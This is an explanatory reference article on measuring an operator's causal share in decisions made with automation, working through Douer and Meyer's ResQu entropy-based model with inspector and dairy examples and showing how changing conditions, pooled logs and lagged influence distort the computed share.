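# How an operator's causal responsibility changes as people, automation and conditions change

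## What does it mean to say that an operator caused part of an outcome?

Pilots, radiologists, bank clerks and factory inspectors now make many of their decisions together with automation, meaning technical systems that gather information, recommend an action or carry it out. When such a decision ends in harm, people ask how much of the harm came from the person and how much from the machine. The operator's causal responsibility is how much the operator's actions contributed to the outcome. The operator is whoever uses, supervises or can overrule the automation, which may be as simple as a warning light or as complex as an AI agent. Since the late 2010s, engineers have had a way to express this responsibility as a number. The calculation treats the person, the machine and their surroundings as fixed, but in practice people learn and tire, suppliers update software, and the conditions of use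 change.

An inspector accepts or rejects each item that comes off a production line, aided by a device that shows a red light if it classifies the item as defective and a green light if not. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment based on this scenario, with rectangles on a screen representing the items. We can extend this scenario over two years. In the first weeks, the inspector can only roughly tell good items from bad and relies on the light when unsure. A year later, the inspector has become skilled at telling them apart and often overrules the device. The factory then buys a much better device, and the inspector sensibly defers to it more. Finally, the factory changes its parts supplier, and defects become rare. In each of these four periods, one defective item gets past the inspector,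 and the log records a green light, an accepted item and a customer complaint. Did the inspector contribute equally to all four outcomes?

On one common test of causation, the inspector is a cause of all four failures, because no item leaves the factory unless the inspector accepts it. Under this test, which lawyers abbreviate to NESS, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) recommends the test and stresses that an actor need only be a cause, not the sole or most important one.

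But the test gives only a yes or a no, and the question about the four defects is how much the inspector contributed. With the old device, the defect got through mostly because of the practised inspector's own look at the item. With the new device, the inspector had good reason to rely on the green light. Saying that an operator caused *part* of an outcome is a claim about how much they contributed, which can change even when the test's answer is still yes.

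### One word, several questions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a reckless and incompetent ship's captain who lost his ship. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) recounts, the word "responsibility" served in it for the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his liability. The philosopher Nicole Vincent later sorted such uses into six concepts. Porter and colleagues work with four, which are enough for the inspector:

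- Causal responsibility concerns what the inspector's action did to bring about the shipment of the defect.
- Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with the inspector's post, whether or not the inspector carries them out.
- Legal liability exposes someone to punishment or to a claim for compensation, under rules that vary with the country and the branch of law.
- Moral responsibility includes authorship, which makes it fair to ask the inspector for reasons, and also blame, which the inspector deserves only for falling short of a duty or of ordinary care for others.

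In this scheme, liability and moral authorship both require a causal link, but that link is never sufficient for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Their ignorance casts doubt on whether they deserve blame, but it does not reduce their causal contribution.

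An operator can also have a duty to prevent an outcome without being able to influence it. Porter and colleagues imagine an operator on shore who sees that a remotely controlled ship is heading for a collision but loses the data link before being able to change its course. The operator still has a duty to avoid the collision but no longer has the means. Douer and Meyer (2018) point out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that even an operator with full authority to override a machine may have little influence, if overriding it hardly changes the spread of outcomes. Other people do not always recognize this lack of influence. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found that managers at a dairy held an operator fully responsible for a loss in a scenario where the operator's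 calculated causal share was zero.

A causal share can therefore inform a judgment about damages or blame, but either judgment also depends on the operator's duties, knowledge and available choices.

### Before the harm and after it

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question "What is a person responsible for?" can be about who was at fault or what someone's duties are. Philosophers and psychologists accordingly tend to call causal responsibility backward-looking and role responsibility forward-looking. David Lagnado and Tobias Gerstenberg use the example of Katie, who does not vote in a poll that ends in a tie. Her causal responsibility is the extent to which her not voting produced the tie, and her role responsibility is what others could expect of her as a voter beforehand.

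Engineers make a similar distinction within causal responsibility, which can confuse readers familiar with the philosophical literature. A designer choosing between two alarms wants to know how much the inspector will contribute on average over thousands of future items, whereas an investigator examining one defective item wants to know how much the inspector contributed to that failure. Douer and Meyer built their 2018 model to answer the designer's question.

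A designer can use the operator's average share in outcomes, but an investigator of a single event needs a different measure. The average depends on frequencies, such as how often the inspector accepts an item after a green light and how often after a red one, and a single event doesn't show these. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose separate measures for single events. They also describe an average over past events, computed from records, but it doesn't measure the operator's share in any particular one.

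In one of Douer and Meyer's worked examples, an alarm goes off in a setting where one case in five is real. Based on the alarm alone, the operator should put the chance of a real case at 72 percent. Based on the operator's own observation alone, the chance would be 1 percent. Combining the two sources correctly gives 8 percent, so the operator dismisses the alarm, but the case turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer attribute 79 percent of the information behind this decision to the operator and rate the decision as entirely reasonable. The operator contributed a great deal to a bad outcome but did nothing wrong, because decisions of this kind fail 8 percent of the time even when the operator combines the information correctly.

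### How a person and a device detect things

These calculations use signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments make decisions from ambiguous evidence, to describe the operator and the device. The signal is what they are trying to detect, here a defect, and everything else is noise. For an inspector, reporting a real defect is a hit, overlooking one is a miss, and reporting a defect in a good item is a false alarm.

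Some errors are unavoidable because signal and noise overlap. In the 2019 experiment, defective rectangles were longer on average than intact ones, but some intact rectangles were longer than some defective ones. Two quantities describe any detector, human or mechanical. Detection sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signal and the average noise, measured in standard deviations (a measure of spread). At d′ = 0, the detector cannot tell signal from noise. The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the detector reports a signal.

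The weaker of the two devices in the experiment had a d′ of 1 and a threshold halfway between the average lengths of intact and defective items. It caught 69 percent of the defects and wrongly flagged 31 percent of the intact items. Lowering its threshold to the average length of an intact item would raise the hits to 84 percent, but the device would then flag half of all intact items. Only a higher d′ improves both figures. The stronger device, with a d′ of 2.3, caught 87 percent of the defects and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the intact items.

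How far a red light can be trusted also depends on the share of items that are defective. In the experiment, 40 percent of the items were defective, and a red light from the stronger device was right 82 percent of the time. If only 5 percent were defective, a red light from the same device would be right about 27 percent of the time. Over the inspector's four periods, experience raises the inspector's d′, the purchase raises the device's d′, and the new supplier changes the frequency of signals without changing either sensitivity.

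An inspector who uses the light well keeps two thresholds, rejecting an item for a slight oddity after a red light but only for a glaring fault after a green one. The more weight the inspector gives the light, the wider the gap between the thresholds. For an inspector with a d′ of 1 and the stronger device, Douer and Meyer calculate an ideal gap of 3.9 standard deviations, so wide that the inspector's own look seldom changes the decision. For an inspector with a d′ of 2.3 and the weaker device, the ideal gap is 0.7 standard deviations.

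All of this depends on the inspector's sensitivity staying constant. To make that a reasonable assumption in the laboratory, Douer and Meyer gave each participant 50 practice trials with a device and measured performance on the next 50, a run short enough to avoid fatigue.

### Measuring uncertainty

Getting from error rates to a share takes one more tool. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

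H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0, since the result is never in doubt. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, with no pattern, so tomorrow's weather has 1 bit of uncertainty. A forecast that is right nine times in ten, whether it predicts rain or dry weather, leaves 0.47 bits, the same uncertainty as the lopsided coin. The 0.53 bits it removes are the mutual information between forecast and weather. A perfect forecast would leave no uncertainty, while a forecast made by flipping a fair coin would leave the whole bit, because the coin has no connection with the weather.

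Let X be the inspector's decision and Y the colour of the light. If the colour is enough to predict every decision, H(X|Y) is 0 and the inspector just passes on the device's classification. If the colour doesn't help predict the decision, all of the uncertainty remains, and it must come from the inspector. The ResQu (Responsibility Quantification) model defines the operator's share as the fraction of the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. An inspector who pressed the buttons at random, whatever the light showed, would have a share of 1, so the share doesn't measure how good the decisions are.

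The 2019 experiment included combinations that match three of the inspector's four periods, although it compared different people instead of following one. For an inspector who uses all the evidence perfectly, Douer and Meyer calculate a share of 69 percent when both inspector and device have a d′ of 1. The share rises to 87 percent when the inspector's d′ is 2.3, then falls to 47 percent when the device's d′ is also 2.3. The inspector's average share therefore changes widely, but we cannot tell from these averages what happened with any one missed defect.

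### Machines that go on learning

The inspector's device changes only when the factory replaces it, but some machines change themselves as they operate. Such machines prompted an argument about responsibility well before anyone tried to compute an operator's share. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

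This arrangement fails when a machine learns in use, because its rules on the day of an accident are no longer the ones it was built with. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and later uses them to steer. The rover falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover based its decision on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias also describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Such systems learn by trial and error while people are using them, so errors are part of how they work, and control gradually passes from the programmer to the environment. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to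 be justly held responsible.

The conclusion is open to dispute. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without adequate warning of its dangers. Porter and colleagues maintain that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to people and institutions somewhere in the system's life, unless responsibility can disappear. Matthias's argument also concerns moral and legal responsibility, which he mostly treats together. It shows that the contributions of the rover's operator and programmers are hard to control and predict once the machine has begun to change, not that they contributed nothing to the rover's loss.

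That difficulty was about change from the start. Douer and Meyer cite Matthias when they describe the gap between people and intelligent systems that their model should help to close. But the model, which they had introduced in 2018, applies to a stationary system, whose probabilities do not change over time, and they say it "ignores temporal aspects".

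## How is the operator's share calculated when nothing changes?

When the inspector, the device and the flow of items all stay the same, a long log with two columns is enough for the calculation: the colour of the light and the inspector's decision. Douer and Meyer define the operator's share as

share = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the operator's action and Y is the automation's output. In other words, the share is the part of the operator's behaviour that the automation's output does not predict.

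The dairy control room mentioned earlier is a real example of a share of 0. An alert there tells the operator that a milk container is empty and ready for washing. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and sends the alert while its container still holds milk. Douer and colleagues calculated that an alert is right 99.975 percent of the time. The operators estimated that their own judgment of whether a container was empty was right nine times in ten. Even when an operator suspects that the container is full, there is a 99.8 percent chance that it is empty. Washing a full container ruins the milk and costs 5,040 shekels, while checking an empty one costs 750. At those odds, obeying the alert costs 11 shekels on average and checking costs 748. The best operator therefore always obeys, so H(X|Y) and the share are both 0, even though the operator presses the button that starts the wash.

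When the share is 1, the operator's action is statistically independent of the output, which Douer and Meyer interpret as full causal responsibility. The formula gives no value for an operator who always does the same thing, such as an inspector who accepts every item, because the uncertainty about the action, H(X), is then 0.

The operator's share is 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, I(X;Y) / H(X), which statisticians have long used to measure how strongly two variables are associated. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the connection but stress that they apply the number within a model of how information moves through the whole system.

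### From the sensor to the action

In that model, the person and the machine are two parallel chains that can pass information to each other. Each chain has four stages, which Douer and Meyer took from the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. For the inspector and the device, they are:

1. Acquiring information: the device measures the item, and the inspector looks at it.
2. Analysing the information: each works out how likely the item is to be defective, and the inspector can take the light into account.
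3. Selecting an action: the device shows red or green, and the inspector decides whether to reject the item.
4. Implementing the action: the item is shipped or scrapped.

The general formula allows for any division of this work between the two:

share = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the action that the joint system carries out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. If a car brakes by itself before the driver can react, the automation alone determines Z. But the inspector always makes the final decision, so Z is the same as X. Douer and Meyer also replace the automation's variables with a single one, its classification of the item, which gives the short formula.

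Douer and Meyer attribute to the operator all the uncertainty that the automation's output leaves unexplained. They assume that no noise arises inside the joint system, so only the operator could have produced it. If the reject button jammed at random, the jams would count towards the inspector's share.

Under the same approach, the operator's share is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack ("in the loop") or the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it ("on the loop"). This is because, leaving time pressure aside, the same information flows through both designs. The distinction between them matters in debates about autonomous weapons, which are Douer and Meyer's main example.

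### One case in full

In one condition of the 2019 experiment, the device (d′ = 2.3) is much better than the inspector (d′ = 1), and 40 percent of the items are defective. Douer and Meyer give the inspector's theoretical share as 12 percent, which we can reproduce step by step.

We start with the threshold for an inspector who has no device. A correct decision earns 1 point, rejecting an intact item costs 1 point, and accepting a defective one costs 2. The best threshold is a likelihood ratio, β, which states how many times more probable the observed length must be for a defective item than for an intact one before the inspector should reject. It equals the odds that an item is intact, multiplied by what is at stake with an intact item and divided by what is at stake with a defective one:

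β = (0.6 / 0.4) × (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1.

At a ratio of 1, the inspector should reject any item whose length is more typical of defective items than of intact ones. This puts the cutoff halfway between the two average lengths. The device uses the same threshold. Its d′ is 2.3, so each average lies 1.15 standard deviations from the device's cutoff, and the device correctly classifies 87.5 percent of defective items and the same percentage of intact ones.

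The light changes the odds that an item is defective. Of 10,000 items, 4,000 are defective, and the device shows red for 3,500 of these. It also shows red for 750 of the 6,000 intact items, so an item with a red light has an 82 percent chance of being defective. Among the 5,750 items with a green light, 500 are defective, or 9 percent. When these new odds replace 0.6 / 0.4, the best threshold is about 1/7 after a red light and 7 after a green one.

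To convert a threshold into a length, we divide its natural logarithm by the inspector's d′. The cutoffs are then −1.95 and +1.95 standard deviations from the midpoint, which is the gap of 3.9 mentioned earlier. After a red light, the inspector should accept only items at least 1.45 standard deviations shorter than the average intact item. After a green light, the inspector should reject only items at least 1.45 standard deviations longer than the average defective one. Few items are so extreme, as the expected counts show:

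| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 4,169 | 81 | 4,250 |
| Green light | 75 | 5,675 | 5,750 |
| Total | 4,244 | 5,756 | 10,000 |

After a red light, the inspector accepts 1.9 percent of the items, which leaves 0.1361 bits of uncertainty about the decision. After a green light, the inspector rejects 1.3 percent, which leaves 0.1005 bits. Weighting these by how often each colour appears gives

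H(X|Y) = 0.425 × 0.1361 + 0.575 × 0.1005 = 0.1156 bits.

Without the light, we would know only that the inspector rejects 42.4 percent of all items, so H(X) is 0.983 bits. The share is 0.1156 / 0.983 = 0.118, or about 12 percent.

The inspector overrules the light on only 156 of the 10,000 items, or 1.6 percent. The share does not measure this rate, because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare exceptions that are hard to predict. It also does not measure how much the inspector helps. Of the 156 interventions, 93 are right and 63 are wrong, so the inspector raises the proportion of correct decisions from 87.5 to 87.8 percent.

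The 2018 paper has the correct formula for repeating the calculation. It subtracts H(Y) from the joint entropy H(X,Y), the uncertainty about both variables together, to get H(X|Y). The 2019 paper on the experiment and the dairy study both print H(X,Y) − H(X) instead, which is the uncertainty about the light once we know the decision. This error makes almost no difference in the case above, because red lights and rejections are about equally common. It matters more in another condition of the experiment, where the device's threshold is so low that it shows red for almost 80 percent of the items. There, the correct formula gives a share of 73 percent and the misprinted one gives 48 percent. Douer and Meyer report 73 percent, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

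### How the share depends on skill

The first of two propositions in the 2018 paper is that the operator's share rises with the operator's sensitivity and falls as the automation's sensitivity rises. This is because dividing by a larger d′ brings the inspector's two cutoffs closer together, so the colour of the light affects fewer decisions. A more sensitive device pushes the cutoffs apart because its light changes the odds more.

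Douer and Meyer's second proposition is that the operator's share tends to 0 as the ratio of the automation's sensitivity to the operator's grows without limit, and to 1 as the ratio approaches 0. It assumes that right and wrong decisions have the same values for both. In the example they plotted, where one case in five was a real target, the share was below 20 percent when the automation was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to 0 when it was more than three times as sensitive. The operator was almost fully responsible when the automation was less than a third as sensitive.

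Between these extremes, the share depends on how good the operator and the automation are, as well as on the ratio between them. When the two are equally good, the operator's share in Douer and Meyer's example is 60 to 80 percent if both are poor detectors and 40 to 60 percent if both are good. The share is lower for good detectors because good automation is useful even to a good operator, while poor automation adds little even to a poor operator's judgment.

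Different thresholds can affect the operator's share as much as different skills. In the condition with the very low threshold, the device and the inspector have the same d′ values as in the worked case, 2.3 and 1. But the device's threshold is set so low, to avoid missing defects, that only about half of its red lights are right. The inspector therefore has to look closely at the item after a red light, and the theoretical share rises from 12 to 73 percent.

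### What the calculation assumes

The definition requires a system to be ergodic as well as stationary, which means that we can learn its probabilities from one long record. Suppose a factory tosses a coin on its first day to choose between two devices and then always uses the chosen one. The probabilities never change after that, but the factory's log covers the inspector's work with only one of the devices, so we cannot calculate the average over both from it.

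The theoretical shares require further assumptions. In the worked case, the lengths of intact and defective items are normally distributed with the same spread. The inspector places the same value on each outcome as the device's designers do, and these values do not depend on the colour of the light. The inspector is rational and knows how good the device is and what its threshold is, but not whether it is right about a given item.

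The inspector and the device also have to make their errors independently. That is, once we know whether an item is defective, knowing the inspector's impression of it must not help us predict the device's measurement. This is plausible if they examine different properties of the item, such as its length and its temperature. If both can mistake the same harmless scratch for a crack, they will agree more often than the calculation predicts.

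The assumptions about rationality and knowledge are needed only to predict a share from d′ and thresholds. An analyst can also compute a share from what operators actually did, as Douer and Meyer did in their laboratory tests. This still requires stationarity and ergodicity, because the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the log.

The calculation is also often harder than the two-by-two table suggests. The general formula needs the joint probabilities of every relevant action and automation variable, and the number of these probabilities grows quickly with the number of measurements. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) notes that formal measures of responsibility, including those from information theory, require so much computation that they are limited to fairly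 simple cases with few actions and states. For vehicles and pedestrians sharing a space, the paper proposes a different measure, which compares the safe moves that one party's action leaves open to another with those that would have remained if the first party had moved as expected.

### Agreement without influence

We can test the formula on inspectors who never look at the light. The device has no influence on their decisions, so a measure of causal contribution should give them all a share of 1. The formula gives 1 to an inspector who decides by tossing a coin, but not to one who never makes a mistake.

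The calculation for the infallible inspector is this reference's own and uses the same device as the worked case. After a red light, 82 percent of the items are defective, so the infallible inspector rejects 82 percent of them, and the uncertainty about the decision is 0.672 bits. After a green light, the inspector rejects 9 percent, and the uncertainty is 0.426 bits. Then

H(X|Y) = 0.425 × 0.672 + 0.575 × 0.426 = 0.531 bits.

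The inspector rejects exactly the 40 percent of items that are defective, so H(X) is 0.971 bits and the share is 0.531 / 0.971, or about 55 percent. The remaining 45 percent arises because the light and the inspector both respond to whether the item is defective, so the light helps us predict the inspector's decision without influencing it.

The same calculation for inspectors of intermediate skill, all of whom ignore the light, gives a steady decline:

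| Inspector who ignores the light | Correct decisions | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% |
| d′ = 1 | 69% | 94% |
| d′ = 2.3 | 87% | 77% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 55% |

As these inspectors get better, they agree with a good device more often and their share shrinks, even though the device never affects what they do.

This result contradicts part of the second proposition. If we keep the device's d′ at 2.3 and let the inspector's d′ grow without limit, the ratio of the device's d′ to the inspector's approaches 0, so the share should approach 1, but it approaches 55 percent. In their proof, Douer and Meyer correctly argue that a rational operator with far better judgment will rely on that judgment and disregard the automation. They then conclude that the operator's action must be statistically independent of the automation's output, but this does not follow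 if the automation can tell defective items from intact ones. The limit still holds if the ratio shrinks because the automation gets worse, since a useless device's output is unrelated to anything. The other half of the proposition, that the share tends to 0 when the automation is far superior, is also unaffected.

The general formula would lower the infallible inspector's share further. It treats as known everything the automation measured, including the device's exact reading, which the inspector never sees. This reading predicts the item's condition better than the colour alone does, so it also better predicts what an infallible inspector will do.

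Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, accept mutual information as a measure of causal strength when two variables are associated only because one influences the other. They reject it when the variables have a common cause, because mutual information can then be above zero even if neither variable influences the other. For the inspector and the light, the common cause is the condition of the item.

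Janzing and colleagues explain why holding the common cause fixed, by looking at intact and defective items separately, does not solve this problem in general. If the device were almost perfect, its light would be practically a copy of the item's condition, so it would almost always be red for defective items. Among those items, the light could not help to predict the decision, and it would seem to have no influence even on an inspector who followed it blindly. Their measure instead compares the system with one in which they have cut the causal link.

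Researchers who study reliance on AI advice face the same difficulty, and many handle it by collecting more data. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and leave it undefined when the two agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise warns that one cannot infer reliance when the initial human decision matches the advice. By this standard, the coin-tosser and the infallible inspector both correctly have a reliance of zero.

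To apply such a definition, we need to know what the person would have decided alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to find out. Researchers can ask people for an initial decision before showing them the advice, or compare people who receive advice with a control group who judge the same cases without it. The factory's log includes no initial decisions and no control group. It shows that the light was green and that the inspector accepted the item, which is equally consistent with the inspector following the light and with the inspector reaching the same decision independently.

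Measuring the operator's contribution directly, instead of crediting the operator with whatever the automation leaves unexplained, would not remove the problem. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) takes this approach to texts that people write with AI. It divides the information that a person's input shares with the finished text by the total information in the text. If we treat the inspector's look at the item as the input and the decision as the product, the coin-tosser gets 0 and the infallible inspector gets 1, which seems much fairer. But the error would now favour the operator. An inspector who saw the item and then simply obeyed the light would get some credit, because what the inspector saw tends to agree with the light.

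### An average guide for design

Douer and Meyer can reply that they built the model for designers, who need only an average. A designer who assumes that operators are rational will not plan for one who decides by tossing a coin. Douer and Meyer also call the share the operator's *unique* contribution. A designer might reasonably say that an inspector who usually reaches the same verdict as a good device makes a smaller unique contribution, even if the inspector never looks at the light.

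The objection doesn't matter much for this purpose. With a device whose d′ is 2.3, the theoretical share is 12 percent for an inspector with a d′ of 1 and 47 percent for one with a d′ of 2.3, and it approaches 55 percent as the inspector becomes infallible. It makes sense that the share rises with the inspector's ability, and a designer who learns that the operator's share would be 12 percent has good reason to ask what the operator is there for. Douer and Meyer recommend varying the inputs to see how much the share changes, and they note that a rough idea of the ratio between human and automation abilities may be enough.

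The objection matters more when someone treats the share as a division of causes. The inspector with a share of 47 percent would have a share of only 77 percent without looking at the light, so the 47 percent does not mean that the device caused the other 53 percent of the decisions. Douer and Meyer hope their measure may also change how the law treats operators. A court that attributed the missing 23 percentage points to the device would mistake the inspector's skill for dependence on it.

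## Why does the calculation fail when something changes?

An analyst can take the probabilities for the calculation from a log only if they stayed the same throughout it. In 2018, Douer and Meyer acknowledged that an analyst cannot infer them while a system is changing, for example while people are learning and their involvement rises or falls. They suggested calculating the share at several times and checking whether it converges, perhaps once performance has stabilised. In 2023, they added fatigue as an example and recommended limiting the calculation to stationary periods where possible.

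An analyst who ignores this advice can still apply the formula to the log of the inspector's two years, even though it covers four different periods. The result is a pooled estimate, a share computed as if all the records came from one unchanging system. The derivation and numerical cases that follow are this reference's own illustrations of how far such an estimate can be from the truth.

### What pooling adds

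Suppose an inspector rejects every item in January and accepts every item in February. Within each month the decision is never in doubt, so its entropy is 0. In the combined log, half of the decisions are rejections, so the entropy is 1 bit for someone who doesn't know the month.

Let T be the period that a log entry comes from. The total uncertainty about a decision is the uncertainty that remains when we know the period, plus the information that the period gives us. The same is true if we already know the colour of the light. This is the chain rule of information theory:

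H(X) = H(X|T) + I(X;T)

H(X|Y) = H(X|Y,T) + I(X;T|Y).

The last term, I(X;T|Y), is the amount by which knowing the period reduces our uncertainty about the decision when we already know the colour. Dividing the second line by the first gives

pooled share = [H(X|Y,T) + I(X;T|Y)] / [H(X|T) + I(X;T)].

Without the two information terms, this fraction would be an average of each period's share, with more weight on longer periods and on periods in which the decisions varied more. We call this average the within-period share.

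The term I(X;T|Y) is above 0 when the inspector responds to the same colour differently in different periods. It raises the pooled share because the pooled calculation attributes to the inspector all variation that the light doesn't explain, including this variation over time. The term I(X;T) is above 0 when the inspector rejects more items in one period than in another, and it lowers the pooled share. The pooled share is too high if I(X;T|Y) divided by I(X;T) is larger than the within-period share, and too low if the ratio is smaller.

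Neuroscientists have had a similar problem when estimating how much information a nerve cell's firing carries about a sound. They play the sound many times, calculate the entropy of all the responses together, and subtract the average entropy of the responses at each moment. *Information In The Non-Stationary Case* (Vu, Yu and Kass, 2008) proved that, as the number of repetitions grows, this difference approaches the average divergence between the cell's responses at one moment and its responses over the whole recording. If the sound and the response are stationary and ergodic, this is the mutual information between them. Otherwise, it only measures how much the response varies over time. I(X;T) is the same quantity, with months in place of moments.

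### Three misleading logs

Each of the following logs covers two months with equal numbers of items. Obeying the light means rejecting an item after a red light and accepting it after a green one.

In the first log, the light is red for half of the items. The inspector always obeys it in month one and always does the opposite in month two. Within each month the light predicts every decision, so both monthly shares are 0. In the combined log, the inspector rejects half of the red-light items and half of the green-light items, so the light seems unrelated to the decisions and the pooled share is 1.

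In the second log, the light is again red for half of the items. The inspector always obeys the light in month one and flips a coin in month two, so the inspector's share of responsibility is 0 in the first month and 1 in the second. Over both months, the decision agrees with the light 75 percent of the time, so knowing the light's color leaves 0.81 bits of the decision's 1 bit of uncertainty. The pooled share is therefore 0.81, although the average of the two monthly shares is 0.5.

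In the third log, the inspector's decision agrees with the light 90 percent of the time after either colour in both months, but the light is red for 10 percent of the items in month one and 90 percent in month two. In month one, the inspector rejects 18 percent of the items, so H(X) is 0.68 bits. H(X|Y), the uncertainty that remains once the colour is known, is 0.47 bits, which gives a share of 0.69. In month two, the inspector rejects 82 percent, which gives the same share. In the combined log, the inspector rejects half of the items, so H(X) rises to 1 bit while H(X|Y) is still 0.47. The pooled share is 0.47, lower than in either month.

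| Bits per decision | Reverses the rule | Starts flipping a coin | Sees more red lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(X\|Y,T) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| I(X;T\|Y) | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| H(X\|T) | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| I(X;T) | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Within-period share | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Pooled share | 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

The calculation gives less credit to the inspector who sees more red lights because red lights and rejections both become more common in month two. The date is a common cause, much as the condition of the item is in the case of the infallible inspector, so the light predicts the decisions better across both months than within either one.

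The inspector's choice to reverse the rule does not justify the share of 1 in the first log. An inspector who chooses to obey the light for both months gets a share of 0, so the model counts only decisions that the light leaves open, not the choice of a rule. The log would also look the same if the factory had swapped the meanings of the two colours and told the inspector.

Even if the reversal was the inspector's own idea, it was a single choice, and the pooled calculation counts it again with every item. With 1,000 items a month, the calculation gives 2,000 bits of unexplained uncertainty. Suppose someone had seen all the lights and knew that the inspector switched from obeying them to doing the opposite, but not when. They could reconstruct every decision with about 11 more bits, which is enough to identify which of the 2,000 items came first after the switch.

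An analyst cannot detect any of these errors from the counts alone, because a steady inspector could produce the same totals. The first log's totals match those of an inspector who flips a coin for both months. The second log's match those of an inspector who agrees with the light 75 percent of the time throughout. The third log's match those of an inspector who agrees 90 percent of the time with a light that is red for half of the items throughout. For these three inspectors, shares of 1, 0.81 and 0.47, respectively, are correct.

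Vu and colleagues found a similar coincidence in recordings from one nerve cell of a zebra finch. The standard estimate was 0.77 bits per 10 milliseconds for an artificial, stationary sound and 0.76 for natural song. The divergence stayed at roughly the same level throughout the artificial sound, but during the song it was nearly flat for long stretches and then jumped, often where a burst of song began or ended. They therefore recommend plotting the divergence over time instead of relying on its average.

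### Calculating each period separately

Dating the entries and calculating a share for each period removes the pooling error if the analyst knows when the periods begin and end, but the relevant change may not appear in any technical record. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 people worked on a detection task with automation. People tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it advised them. A manager can therefore start a new period by redefining the inspector's job, even if the device stays the same.

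Gohil, Cliff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross Mutual Information* that we also cannot directly compare estimates from separate periods. An estimate from one period assumes that we know the period, which can hide part of an association or add to it. Both happen in the logs above. When red lights become more common, the light and the decision share 0.21 bits of information in each month but 0.53 bits in the combined log. We can already guess both well from the month, so the light adds less information about the decision once we know the month. When the inspector reverses the rule, the light and the decision share 1 bit in each month but nothing in the combined log.

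Holding the month fixed can reveal an association as well as remove one. *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) describes the belief that it can only remove one as a misunderstanding, and gives a counterexample. Two inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither input alone helps to predict the output, but together they determine it. The light and the month determine the inspector's decision in the same way.

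Gohil and colleagues propose judging the data from each period by the associations in a common reference record. If we use the combined log as the reference for the inspector who starts flipping a coin, the light and the decision share 0.58 bits in month one and −0.21 bits in month two. The negative value means the pattern in the combined log describes the decisions in month two worse than assuming no link between the light and the decision. This may be a useful warning, but we cannot use the value in the ResQu formula because the resulting share of responsibility would be greater than 1.

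Gohil and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on the question. The pooled share correctly describes how hard the inspector's decisions are to predict for someone who sees the lights but not the dates. Someone investigating a defect knows the date of the failure and wants to know what determined decisions at that time. The share from that period is the better starting point for them, although they can't rank it against another period's share without considering what else had changed.

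### Influence that arrives late

The formula can also fail when no probabilities change. Suppose the light is red or green at random, like a fair coin, and the inspector rejects an item if the light was red for the previous item and accepts it if the light was green. The automation determines every decision after the first, but the current light doesn't help us predict the current decision because it is unrelated to the previous light. H(X|Y) and H(X) are therefore both 1 bit, and the formula gives the operator a share of 1.

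This could happen if the display lagged by one item and the inspector obeyed whatever colour was showing. The log would pair each decision with the device's classification of the current item, although the inspector was responding to the classification of the previous one. The system is stationary and ergodic, so it meets Douer and Meyer's conditions for the calculation. The error arises because the formula compares only values from the same item.

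The size of the error depends on how often a light has the same colour as the one before it. If this happens 90 percent of the time, the inspector's decisions agree with the current light 90 percent of the time and the calculated share drops to 0.47, although the inspector still contributes nothing.

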